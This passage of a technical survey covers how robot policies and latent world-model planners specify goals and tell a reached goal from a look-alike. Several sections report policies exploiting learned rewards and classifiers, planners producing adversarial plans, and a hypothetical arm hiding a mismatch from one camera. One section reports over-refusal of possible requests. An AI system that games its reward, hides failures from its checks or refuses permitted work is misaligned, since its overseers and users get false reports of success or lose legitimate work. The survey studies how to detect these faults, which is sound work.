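If the red mug is missing and the detector correctly finds nothing, the mask is empty and there is no target to approach. If the detector marks a blue mug instead, the policy receives the same kind of white box as for the red one, and approaching the blue mug earns full reward. The policy also receives the camera image, which shows the mug's colour, but it is not rewarded for checking it. Whether the policy accepts a substitute therefore depends almost entirely on the detector.

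### A few examples of success

A user can also supply several pictures of success that differ in everything that doesn't matter. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, five are enough to produce a success judge for a new task. The classifier first practises on 122 other tasks, each a particular arrangement of two objects, such as one to the left of the other. For a new task, it changes its parameters θ by one step:

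θ′ = θ − α · ∇ Σₖ L(1, f(oₖ; θ))

Here f(oₖ; θ) is the probability of success that the classifier gives to example picture oₖ, L is the error when the right answer is 1, and α is the step size. The five pictures show only successes, but each practice task also included about 45 failures. Training set the starting θ so that, after the step, the classifier could also recognize failures.

The researchers put the arm in a random position in each practice picture, so copying its pose should get no reward. They also set any reward below a threshold to zero, so a partly right outcome gets no reward, even though it would reduce a latent distance. If every available outcome falls below the threshold, the reward does not favor the apple over an empty coaster.

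They compared the classifier with pixel distance and with distance in an autoencoder's embedding, each measured to the nearest of the five pictures. In a simulated navigation task, the agent reached the right object in 77.8 percent of trials with the classifier, 33 percent with pixels and 44 percent with the autoencoder. In a task where a gripper shaped a rope, the median error was 0.27 with the classifier, 0.54 with pixels and 0.59 with the autoencoder. When the rope policy did badly, it usually still earned a high reward, so it was exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

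On a real arm that had to arrange objects it had not seen in training, the classifier again did better than the two distances. Its most common cause of failure was unfamiliar distractors. Only about a third of the practice pictures contained distractors, and the researchers suggest that a wider range of distractors would help.

In the practice data, the failures for each task apparently showed the same two objects in other arrangements, so the classifier also never had to reject the right arrangement of the wrong objects. It might accept a knife to the right of a plate when the examples show a fork there.

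The user can broaden the goal by varying the pictures, for example by adding one of a blue mug to show that colour doesn't matter. But the user cannot exclude a particular object this way, because all the pictures show successful outcomes.

### A written instruction

A goal given in words specifies only the properties it names. "Put the red mug on the coaster" allows any red mug, any arm pose and any lighting. In practice, a policy's training may affect which of the permitted outcomes it favors. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several networks a scene with four cans and the instruction to move any can to the bowl. One network, trained on images, words and movements together, chose the red can 61 percent of the time and the black one 36 percent. Another, which learned movements from images before it received any words, chose each of the four at least sometimes.

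If an instruction asks for a red mug and the scene contains none, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) treats saying so as a good response. Most vision-language-action policies output only movements, so researchers have to infer how a policy handles such a request from how the arm moves.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks on which leading policies succeed more than 90 percent of the time. One instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they removed the dressing, the arm grasped the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup in its place, the arm grasped the soup. When they restored the dressing and replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, the arm made nearly the same movement and still grasped the dressing.

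The soup looks like a substitute, but the other two results suggest a simpler explanation, that the arm went to the usual place and closed on whatever was there. These are individual demonstrations, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues don't report how often each result occurred.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports results for eight policies. The researchers made 1,413 LIBERO instructions impossible and ran each with and without a warning to check the request, for a total of 2,826 tasks. In one of four groups, the instruction names an object or destination that isn't in the scene. The scene is unchanged, so the original object is still there to pick up.

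With valid instructions, the policies completed the original tasks in this group 90 percent of the time on average. When the instruction named an item that was absent, they still completed the original task 64 percent of the time, moving something the user had not asked for. This rate ranged from 32 percent for OpenVLA to 79 percent for OpenVLA-OFT.

Policies that failed to complete the original task still tended to move toward its target. Hou and colleagues measured how much closer the gripper came to the original target under the impossible instruction, as a share of how much closer it came under a valid one. In runs across all four groups where the policy failed under the impossible instruction but had succeeded under the valid one, this share averaged between 59 and 74 percent, depending on the policy. They call this Failed Persistence. Individual runs varied widely, so it doesn't describe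 every failure.

The warning asked the policy to check the request and hold back if something was wrong. It reduced completion of the original task under impossible instructions, but it reduced success on valid instructions more. With π₀-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 percentage points, respectively. With OpenVLA, they were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The extra text apparently disrupted these policies in general instead of helping them stop when they should.

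### Habit and substitution

Two faults can put the wrong object on the coaster. A policy acting from habit ignores some or all of the goal and repeats a movement from training. In substitution, the goal guides the choice, but the system accepts an object that only partly fits it. Researchers can tell these faults apart by moving the objects. If the soup is somewhere new and the arm still goes to the old place, the soup's resemblance to the dressing did not influence the grasp.

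In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on six policies and recorded where the gripper first closed. In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five policies almost always closed on whatever was now where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π₀.₅, usually did the same but found the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 episodes.

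The second test kept the scene unchanged but requested a different object in it. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location for the scene's original task, so the new instruction had little effect. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut. The other three, all from the π₀ family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the words select a learned location instead of an object in the picture.

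The researchers traced two pathways from the instruction to the arm's movement in π₀.₅. One runs through the image, where patches that show the named object pick up its name, and the other runs directly from the words. Under a stricter count that excluded ambiguous grasps, the unmodified policy found the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image pathway reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. In the original scenes, π₀.₅ reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct pathway, so ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict between the two pathways.

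π₀.₅ produces a movement by refining random noise in small steps, each with a velocity v. The researchers' correction, PSG, changes it to

ṽ = v + 5·v_g − v_d

where v_g is the contribution of the image pathway and v_d that of the direct one. On the tests with swapped objects, the policy's first grasp landed on the right object 52.6 percent of the time instead of 22.0, and task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent.

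Another method, CAG, amplifies the whole instruction without separating the pathways. With CAG, correct first grasps of the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the other first grasps landed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been during training. The robot was following the remembered location more strongly, though an observer might conclude that it had mistaken the butter for soup.

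Other cases look more like substitution. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had to pick up a patterned bowl from a cabinet. After losing track of it, the agent turned to a bowl on the stove and later tried to grasp a ramekin. Both objects were roughly the right kind of thing, but they stood in different places. In tests by Xu and colleagues, π₀.₅ often chose the wrong object when colours were similar, for example confusing an eggplant with a grape.

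Xu and colleagues also found that π₀.₅ often kept the robot completely still when it was supposed to put an object in a container that already held a different one. They think the policy probably treated the task as finished. A policy replaying its usual movement would have reached for something. If their reading is right, the wrong object satisfied the goal before the robot had moved, much as an image planner would have little to gain from moving if an apple were already on the coaster. But they give no count and report no control with the extra object beside the container, so an unfamiliar scene could also have stopped the policy.

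The two faults need different remedies, and fixing a habit may reveal a tendency to substitute objects. PSG strengthens the link between a name and the matching part of the image, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only with the named object present. If no red mug is in view, the phrase "red mug" may link most strongly to a blue mug or a red apple, and a policy that used to grasp at empty air might pick one of them up instead.

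For the same reason, grasps at absent objects are weak evidence about image planners. A planner that samples actions at random and scores them by latent distance has no learned habit of reaching for a particular place. When it moves the wrong object, the goal picture guided the choice, unless an imitation network proposed the actions.

### What each form leaves open

The table shows each form of goal using the same example, a red mug that belongs on a coaster but is missing. For the two rows with full images, the last column gives the most likely nearest match. For the other rows, it gives an object that could completely satisfy the goal.

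| Form of goal | What it specifies | What it leaves free | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| one full image | everything in view, including the arm | anything hidden or outside the frame, and the route | whatever looks closest to the encoder, or the arm's pose alone |
| images in sequence | the same at each stage, and the order | movements between the stages | an object that the robot can grasp and carry like the mug |
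| close-up of the object | the mug's appearance | its place, the arm and the rest of the scene | a mug of similar colour and shape |
| mask | where the target is in the image | its identity, its destination and the arm's pose | anything the detector marks as the mug |
| a few example images | whatever the examples share, as the classifier reads it | whatever varies between them | another object in the right arrangement |
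| written instruction | the named kind, colour and place | which red mug, and every unnamed detail | another red mug, or something the policy takes for one |

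## Telling a reached goal from a resembled one

### A limit on the remaining distance

The simplest check is to set a limit on the residual distance and have the robot report failure if it cannot get below that limit. In the mug example, a limit of 1.5 rejects the empty coaster, at a distance of 7, but accepts the apple, at 1, as the looser limit of 3 did. It also rejects the blue mug, at 2, which is more useful than the apple.

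A limit strict enough to exclude the apple could also reject real successes, which seldom have a distance of zero. Suppose changes in daylight add between 0 and 2 to every distance. The right mug's distance is then between 0 and 2 and the apple's is between 1 and 3, so no limit separates them. With patch features, the software could estimate the effect of the daylight from untouched parts of the scene and subtract it. This would help only if the estimate's error were smaller than the apple's mismatch of 1.

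The limit should also apply to a new camera image, since a predicted distance can be low for the wrong reason. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that longer searches on released world models can end in plans that score well only because of the model's errors. This happened on up to half of the problems that the cross-entropy method had solved. The paper proposes a round-trip check, in which a second network estimates from the predicted embeddings how far the robot moved. The check penalizes a plan whose actions don't add up to that movement, and it adds at most 3.1 percent to the planning time. A plan to fetch the apple would still pass, because the arm can make the predicted movements.

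### False alarms and false successes

Any limit will reject some real successes or accept some failures, and the two errors affect learning differently. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) compared them by training a simulated arm to reach a position while randomly turning some of its negative rewards into positive ones, or the reverse. The arm still learned the task when a large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply when it was rewarded for failures. A false reward draws the policy back to a state that doesn't achieve the task, while a missing reward only slows learning as long as other successes are still rewarded.

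They therefore tried the strictest threshold, giving a positive reward only when the camera image is identical to the goal image. No two real camera images are identical, so a robot would normally never earn this reward. Lin and colleagues solved this by replacing the goal in 45 percent of the training examples with the image the robot had reached, so that the two matched exactly. The strict threshold delays success only slightly. If the nearest successful state is t steps away and any two successful states are at most d steps apart, the best policy under this reward succeeds within t + d steps.

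In a simulated task of pushing a rope into a pictured shape, only this method and a policy rewarded using the rope's true position became reasonably accurate. Rewards based on three kinds of learned embedding failed. The researchers think the policies exploited these rewards, as policies had already done with learned classifiers. The comparison is rough because they ran each method only twice.

The argument that an exact match produces no false successes assumes each image corresponds to a single state. An identical mug or a hidden object breaks this assumption. Exact matching is also useless as a final check on a real robot, because it would reject every success. A practical check needs some tolerance, and look-alikes can fall within it.

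False successes matter in a final check as well as in training, even though the robot isn't learning from the final check. If the robot tries another object after each rejection, each attempt is another chance for a wrong object to pass. If each of five substitutes has an independent 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Reporting the first rejection is therefore safer than trying every object on the table.

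### Finished or stuck

A robot can decide when to stop by tracking how its planning cost changes over time, rather than by comparing it with a fixed limit. S-JEPA, the planner Hu, He and colleagues built with a noise-based cost, repeatedly computes that cost for a plan of holding still. The cost falls as the scene approaches the goal, and the arm stops when the cost levels off.

On the real arm, this rule agreed with a human judge in 87 of 100 trials with goal images and 92 of 100 with typed instructions. The arm succeeded in 85 and 94 of those trials, respectively. If agreement means that the rule's output matched the judge's verdict on success, a rule that always output "success" would have agreed with the judge about as often. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the failures their rule detected.

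A leveled-off cost alone doesn't show whether a robot has finished or is stuck. The stalled robots that Liu and colleagues observed on Push-T had nearly stopped making relevant movements, so their cost would have leveled off too. The value at which the cost levels off helps tell the two cases apart, since it should be high for a stuck robot and low for a finished one.

Hu and colleagues tested this with a goal image of a banana in a bowl when there was no banana on the table. In all ten trials, the cost of every candidate plan stayed above the stopping level, and the arm correctly did not move. This is the closest published test to the case of the missing mug. However, they report no such trials with ordinary latent distance, and they don't say whether anything resembling a banana lay within reach. The test shows that the cost can reveal a plainly unreachable goal, but an apple on the coaster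 might still bring it below the stopping level.

A matched layout might do so as well, because the evidence that the cost tracks progress mostly concerns the arm. In simulation, the cost averaged 0.25 when the hand was within 3 cm of its pictured pose and 0.51 when it was more than 25 cm away. On the real arm, the rank correlation between the cost and the hand's distance from that pose was 0.61. Neither measurement shows how the cost changes when the hand is in place but the object isn't. In simulation, the correlation was 0.52 with the new cost and 0.50 with latent distance, so the same stopping rule might work about as well with an ordinary planner.

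A robot can also get stuck when the residual distance between its current view and the goal image is small. Hu and colleagues built a version of the two-room task in which the wall has two identical doors, only one of which is open, and the agent cannot see which. The goal lies just beyond the wall, halfway between the doors. DINO-WM's planner reached it in 19 of 50 trials. In 24 of the 31 failures, the agent ended up against the wall directly opposite the goal. The image from there looks much like the goal image, so the residual distance could easily be low enough to pass a success check.

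This happens because a plan through a door has two possible outcomes, and DINO-WM predicts their average, which is farther from the goal than the spot against the wall is. With S-JEPA's cost function, which can account for each outcome separately, the agent reached the goal in 43 of 50 trials.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar problem when an agent may fall through something it is trying to cross. After the fall, the latent distance can be small although the agent can no longer reach the goal. The proposed planner replaces the distance with an estimate of the time to the goal, which can differ from the time back. A small distance with a long estimated time would suggest that the robot is stuck. This check would catch the apple only if the network had learned that no movement turns an apple into a mug.

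### Comparing one object at a time

A single distance for the whole image doesn't show which object is wrong. *Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares scenes piece by piece instead.

1. An encoder based on V-JEPA 2.1 turns a few reference images of the scene into patch features.
2. A second network summarizes these features in 16 embeddings called slots. Ideally, one slot describes the arm, another the table and another the mug.
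3. For each new image, the network divides every patch among the slots in shares that add up to 1. The shares belonging to one slot form its mask, which shows where that content is in the image.
4. A world model predicts how the masks will change after an action.
5. The software computes masks for the goal image with the same 16 slots, and the planner compares the predicted and pictured masks slot by slot.

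The planner's cost includes a transport cost for moving each mask to its place in the goal image. Once the mug no longer overlaps its position in the goal image, moving it farther away may barely change the distance between patch features. The transport cost keeps rising because it multiplies the amount of mask to be moved by the squared distance it has to travel. The calculation also allows parts of a mask to appear or disappear, with a penalty set by a constant ρ.

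Wen and colleagues tested this on 108 tasks with a simulated robot arm. The method in the middle row of the table keeps V-JEPA 2.1's patch features but adds their new predictor, which looks up relevant movements from earlier in the recording.

| System | Reach | Pick | Rotate | Place | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 13/18 | 19/30 | 6/30 | 0/30 | 38/108 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with the new predictor | 16/18 | 22/30 | 13/30 | 12/30 | 63/108 |
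| Slot-JEPA | 18/18 | 27/30 | 25/30 | 23/30 | 93/108 |

The researchers also helped the two systems without slots by guiding them with the true target position until the hand was within 30 cm of it. The new predictor accounts for 25 of the 55 additional successes. Slot-JEPA also succeeded more often than V-JEPA 2.1 on Push-T (92 percent against 58) and on a version with unfamiliar block shapes (58 percent against 46).

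These tests measured planning, but separate masks could also improve the final check. If an empty gripper hovers over the coaster in the pictured pose, the arm's mask matches the goal but the mug's doesn't. To catch this, the check would have to examine each slot separately. Wen and colleagues' planning cost sums the slots and gives more weight to those whose masks have to change most, so a large arm could again outweigh a small mug.

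Separate masks could also expose a substitution. Suppose the mug has its own slot, and the goal image assigns M patches to that slot while the present scene assigns none. The slot's transport cost is then ρ·M, whatever the robot does. Moving the apple to the coaster changes only the apple's mask, so the cost of the mug's slot still indicates that something is missing.

This works only if the slots separate the right objects. Wen and colleagues warn that one slot may cover several objects or only part of one. If the red and blue mugs share a slot, a blue mug on the coaster may match the goal perfectly, instead of having a distance of 2 as in the earlier example.

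The result could be worse if the mug has no slot, which may happen if the reference images were taken after someone removed it. The shares for each patch must add up to 1, so the network has to assign the mug in the goal image to the existing slots. If it uses the apple's slot, the goal masks will show an apple on the coaster, and the planner can match them almost perfectly by putting an apple there. Including the goal image among the reference images might give the mug its own slot, though with only 16 slots this isn't certain. ConfigWM, which selects an object by a phrase, could fail in a similar way when nothing in view fits the phrase. Wen and colleagues did not test a missing object or a substitute.

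### Following an object through the video

A substitute may look right at the end of an attempt but have started somewhere else. If a camera records the whole attempt, software can track the apple from the back of the table to the coaster and report that the object there isn't the mug. Tracking is also the only check described here that could distinguish two identical mugs.

Trackers of this kind usually start from an outline of the object in the first frame and look for the same object in later frames. Early versions compared each frame only with the few before it. Later versions also store older frames and their outlines, which helps them find an object again after it has been hidden or has changed in appearance.

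The evidence that tracking would detect a substitution is indirect. On DAVIS, a collection of videos for testing trackers, Wen and colleagues copied outlines from frame to frame by matching patch features. Their features scored 66.6 out of 100 and V-JEPA 2.1's scored 65.9. The score measures how accurately the outlines fit, so a tracker could score well without being able to detect a swap. Wen and colleagues also show examples in which a slot kept following the same content after an object had left the view. But a slot describes appearance, so a different red mug that came into view later would probably get the same slot.

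Tracking also depends on starting with the right object. If the red mug is missing, the software has to search the current view for the pictured mug and may select the blue one. It would then track the blue mug to the coaster and report that nothing had changed.

A tracker could still help by recording how far each object moved, for example that the apple moved 40 cm and the mug didn't move. This needs no simulator, unlike the repair that Luo and colleagues used for the drawer task. But a successful attempt may also nudge other objects, as in that task, so the software shouldn't reject an attempt only because they moved.

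### A second camera

A robot that hides a mismatch from one camera may leave it visible to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty coaster adds 7 to the distance from the goal in each camera's view, and an arm in the wrong pose adds 4. With one camera, moving the arm in front of the coaster lowers the total from 7 to 4. With two cameras, the total is 14 if the robot does nothing. If the arm blocks the first camera's view of the coaster, that view adds 4 and the second adds 11, because the coaster and the arm are both visible there. The total rises to 15, so the planner no longer gains anything by covering the coaster. Covering it could still lower the total if the mismatch showed strongly in one view and weakly in the other.

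Hu and colleagues measured how much a second view helps when the arm accidentally blocks the camera. With only a fixed camera, the real robot picked up an object in 3 of 10 trials, compared with 6 with only a wrist camera and 9 with both. As the fingers close, the gripper hides the object from the fixed camera, while the wrist camera shows the object and both fingertips. The robot doesn't need to see the grasp to reach a position, which it did in 9 of 10 trials with the fixed camera alone. In simulation, adding a gripper camera raised success from 3 to 28 percent on tasks that involved holding a block.

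These results confirm that a second camera can capture what the first one misses. They don't show that it would reveal an object hidden on purpose, because the robot had no reason to hide anything. A cloth over a toolbox would hide the toolbox from both cameras, although a side view might show a bulge where the goal image shows a flat table. A printed copy of the goal image would fill only one camera's view.

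An extra view does little to rule out the apple, which looks like an apple from every angle. It also requires a goal image from each camera. The final check should apply its distance limit to each view separately, because if the software only adds the distances, a close match in one view can make up for a poor one in the other.

### Searching before giving up

Each of these checks examines what the robot has done. A robot could instead decline the goal, but it must first establish that the mug is missing and not just out of sight. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated buildings, where an agent moves between viewpoints to find an object named in an instruction, and added a NOT-FOUND action. For each original instruction, a language model wrote a second one naming a plausible object that was absent from the same room. An object detector searched the room to confirm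 that the object wasn't there, and people who checked 5 percent of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2 percent of them.

Agents that learned from recorded searches tended to use the new action too early, so adding it was not enough. There are many reasonable routes through a room, and the recordings don't mark when a search is complete. Su and colleagues therefore built ROAM, which uses one network to find the right room and a language model to search it. The table gives percentages for 1,436 instructions, half of them impossible, in unfamiliar buildings. DUET is an earlier navigation network with the new action added.

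| System | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Share of the room's objects seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 69.5 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 82.1 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 82.8 |

Each system decided correctly about two-thirds of the time when it reached the room (the second column divided by the first). Guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are far behind current models, so the scores are weak evidence of what a new agent could do, but the sources of error are still informative.

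Su and colleagues examined the cases in which ROAM with GPT-3.5 declared an object missing that was there. In 55.7 percent of them, the agent had never reached the right room. Another 31.0 percent came from errors or uncertainty in recognizing the object, and 13.3 percent from a poor search. ROAM's performance also depends on how confident the detector must be before an object counts as found, and one setting may not suit every environment.

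The main score gives credit only for a correct decision in the right room. It multiplies this credit by the share of objects seen and reduces it if the search was much shorter or longer than a reference search. An agent that decides correctly after seeing half the objects on half the reference route gets a quarter of the credit. The best system scored 6.1 percent.

A robot arm would usually have less to search than an agent in a building, and it could apply the same principle by checking behind the box and in the cupboard before it declines. With a goal image, though, it has to find the pictured mug rather than any mug. It may miss the right mug in poor light if it requires too close a match, or accept the blue mug if its standard is too loose.

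### Learning to decline from matched pairs

In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in models that edit pictures from written instructions. The robot's problem is similar because systems such as SuSIE use an image editor to produce their goal images. The researchers made 1,050 pairs of requests, each with one possible and one impossible request. Most pairs used the same photograph with different instructions. In the rest, the instruction was to draw a path through a maze, and the impossible maze differed from the possible one by a single blocked cell.

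None of the eight models tested refused more than 1.7 percent of the impossible requests. One request mentioned the third pond from the left in a picture with a single pond. A model could fail by describing ponds that weren't there or by editing the only pond without saying so. SenseNova-U1.0 silently dropped the impossible part and edited something else in 48.1 percent of its responses to impossible requests.

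For a robot, such an edit would put the substituted object in the goal image itself. Asked for a red mug on the coaster when only a blue one is present, the editor might draw the blue mug there. The robot could then match the image exactly and pass any limit on residual distance, so only a comparison with the original words could reveal the error.

Telling the models they were allowed to refuse helped some of them, but they then refused many possible requests too. Shi and colleagues got much better results by training a model on 38,224 matched pairs, a method they call VisTA. The model learned to plan the edit and then draw it when a request was possible, and to explain which requirement it couldn't meet, without drawing anything, when it wasn't. The table gives percentages.

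| Model | Possible edits completed | Impossible requests refused | Possible requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL | 68.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| UniREdit-BAGEL, told it may refuse | 68.3 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| BAGEL, told it may refuse | 34.7 | 55.0 | 28.9 |
| VisTA-BAGEL | 74.3 | 93.0 | 0.8 |

VisTA-BAGEL started from UniREdit-BAGEL and was trained on both possible and impossible edits. A copy trained only on the possible ones completed 72.0 percent of the edits but refused only 0.3 percent of the impossible requests. Replacing the explanations in the training data with generic refusals lowered VisTA-BAGEL's refusal rate to 80.1 percent and its editing success to 66.3 percent. The test used the same seven categories of request as the training, so the model might do worse with other kinds of impossible request.

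The last column matters most when impossible requests are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are impossible. At the rates in the table, VisTA-BAGEL would correctly refuse about 46 of them and wrongly refuse about 8 possible ones, so about 86 percent of its refusals would be right. BAGEL would correctly refuse about 28 and wrongly refuse about 275, so only 9 percent of its refusals would be right, and a user would soon learn to ignore them.

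Developers could build similar pairs for goal images from ordinary robot recordings. An early frame and a later one from the same recording make a pair with a reachable goal. If an image editor removes the mug from the early frame, the goal becomes unreachable, while the rest of the scene stays the same. The editor should also remove an irrelevant object from the reachable pairs, or the network might learn to recognize traces of editing instead of a missing mug.

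Existing planners come close to this but don't account for a missing object. *Predictive but Not Plannable* adds a network that estimates whether one embedding can lead to another within a given number of steps. Its training includes pairs that count as unreachable, but these come from recordings and the world model's predictions, so they may not include a scene where someone has removed the pictured object. A network trained on edited pairs could learn about such scenes, but it would still rely on what the camera shows. If the missing object is a mug in a closed cupboard, the goal may be feasible even though the scene looks exactly like an impossible example, so the robot would have to open the cupboard before declining the goal.
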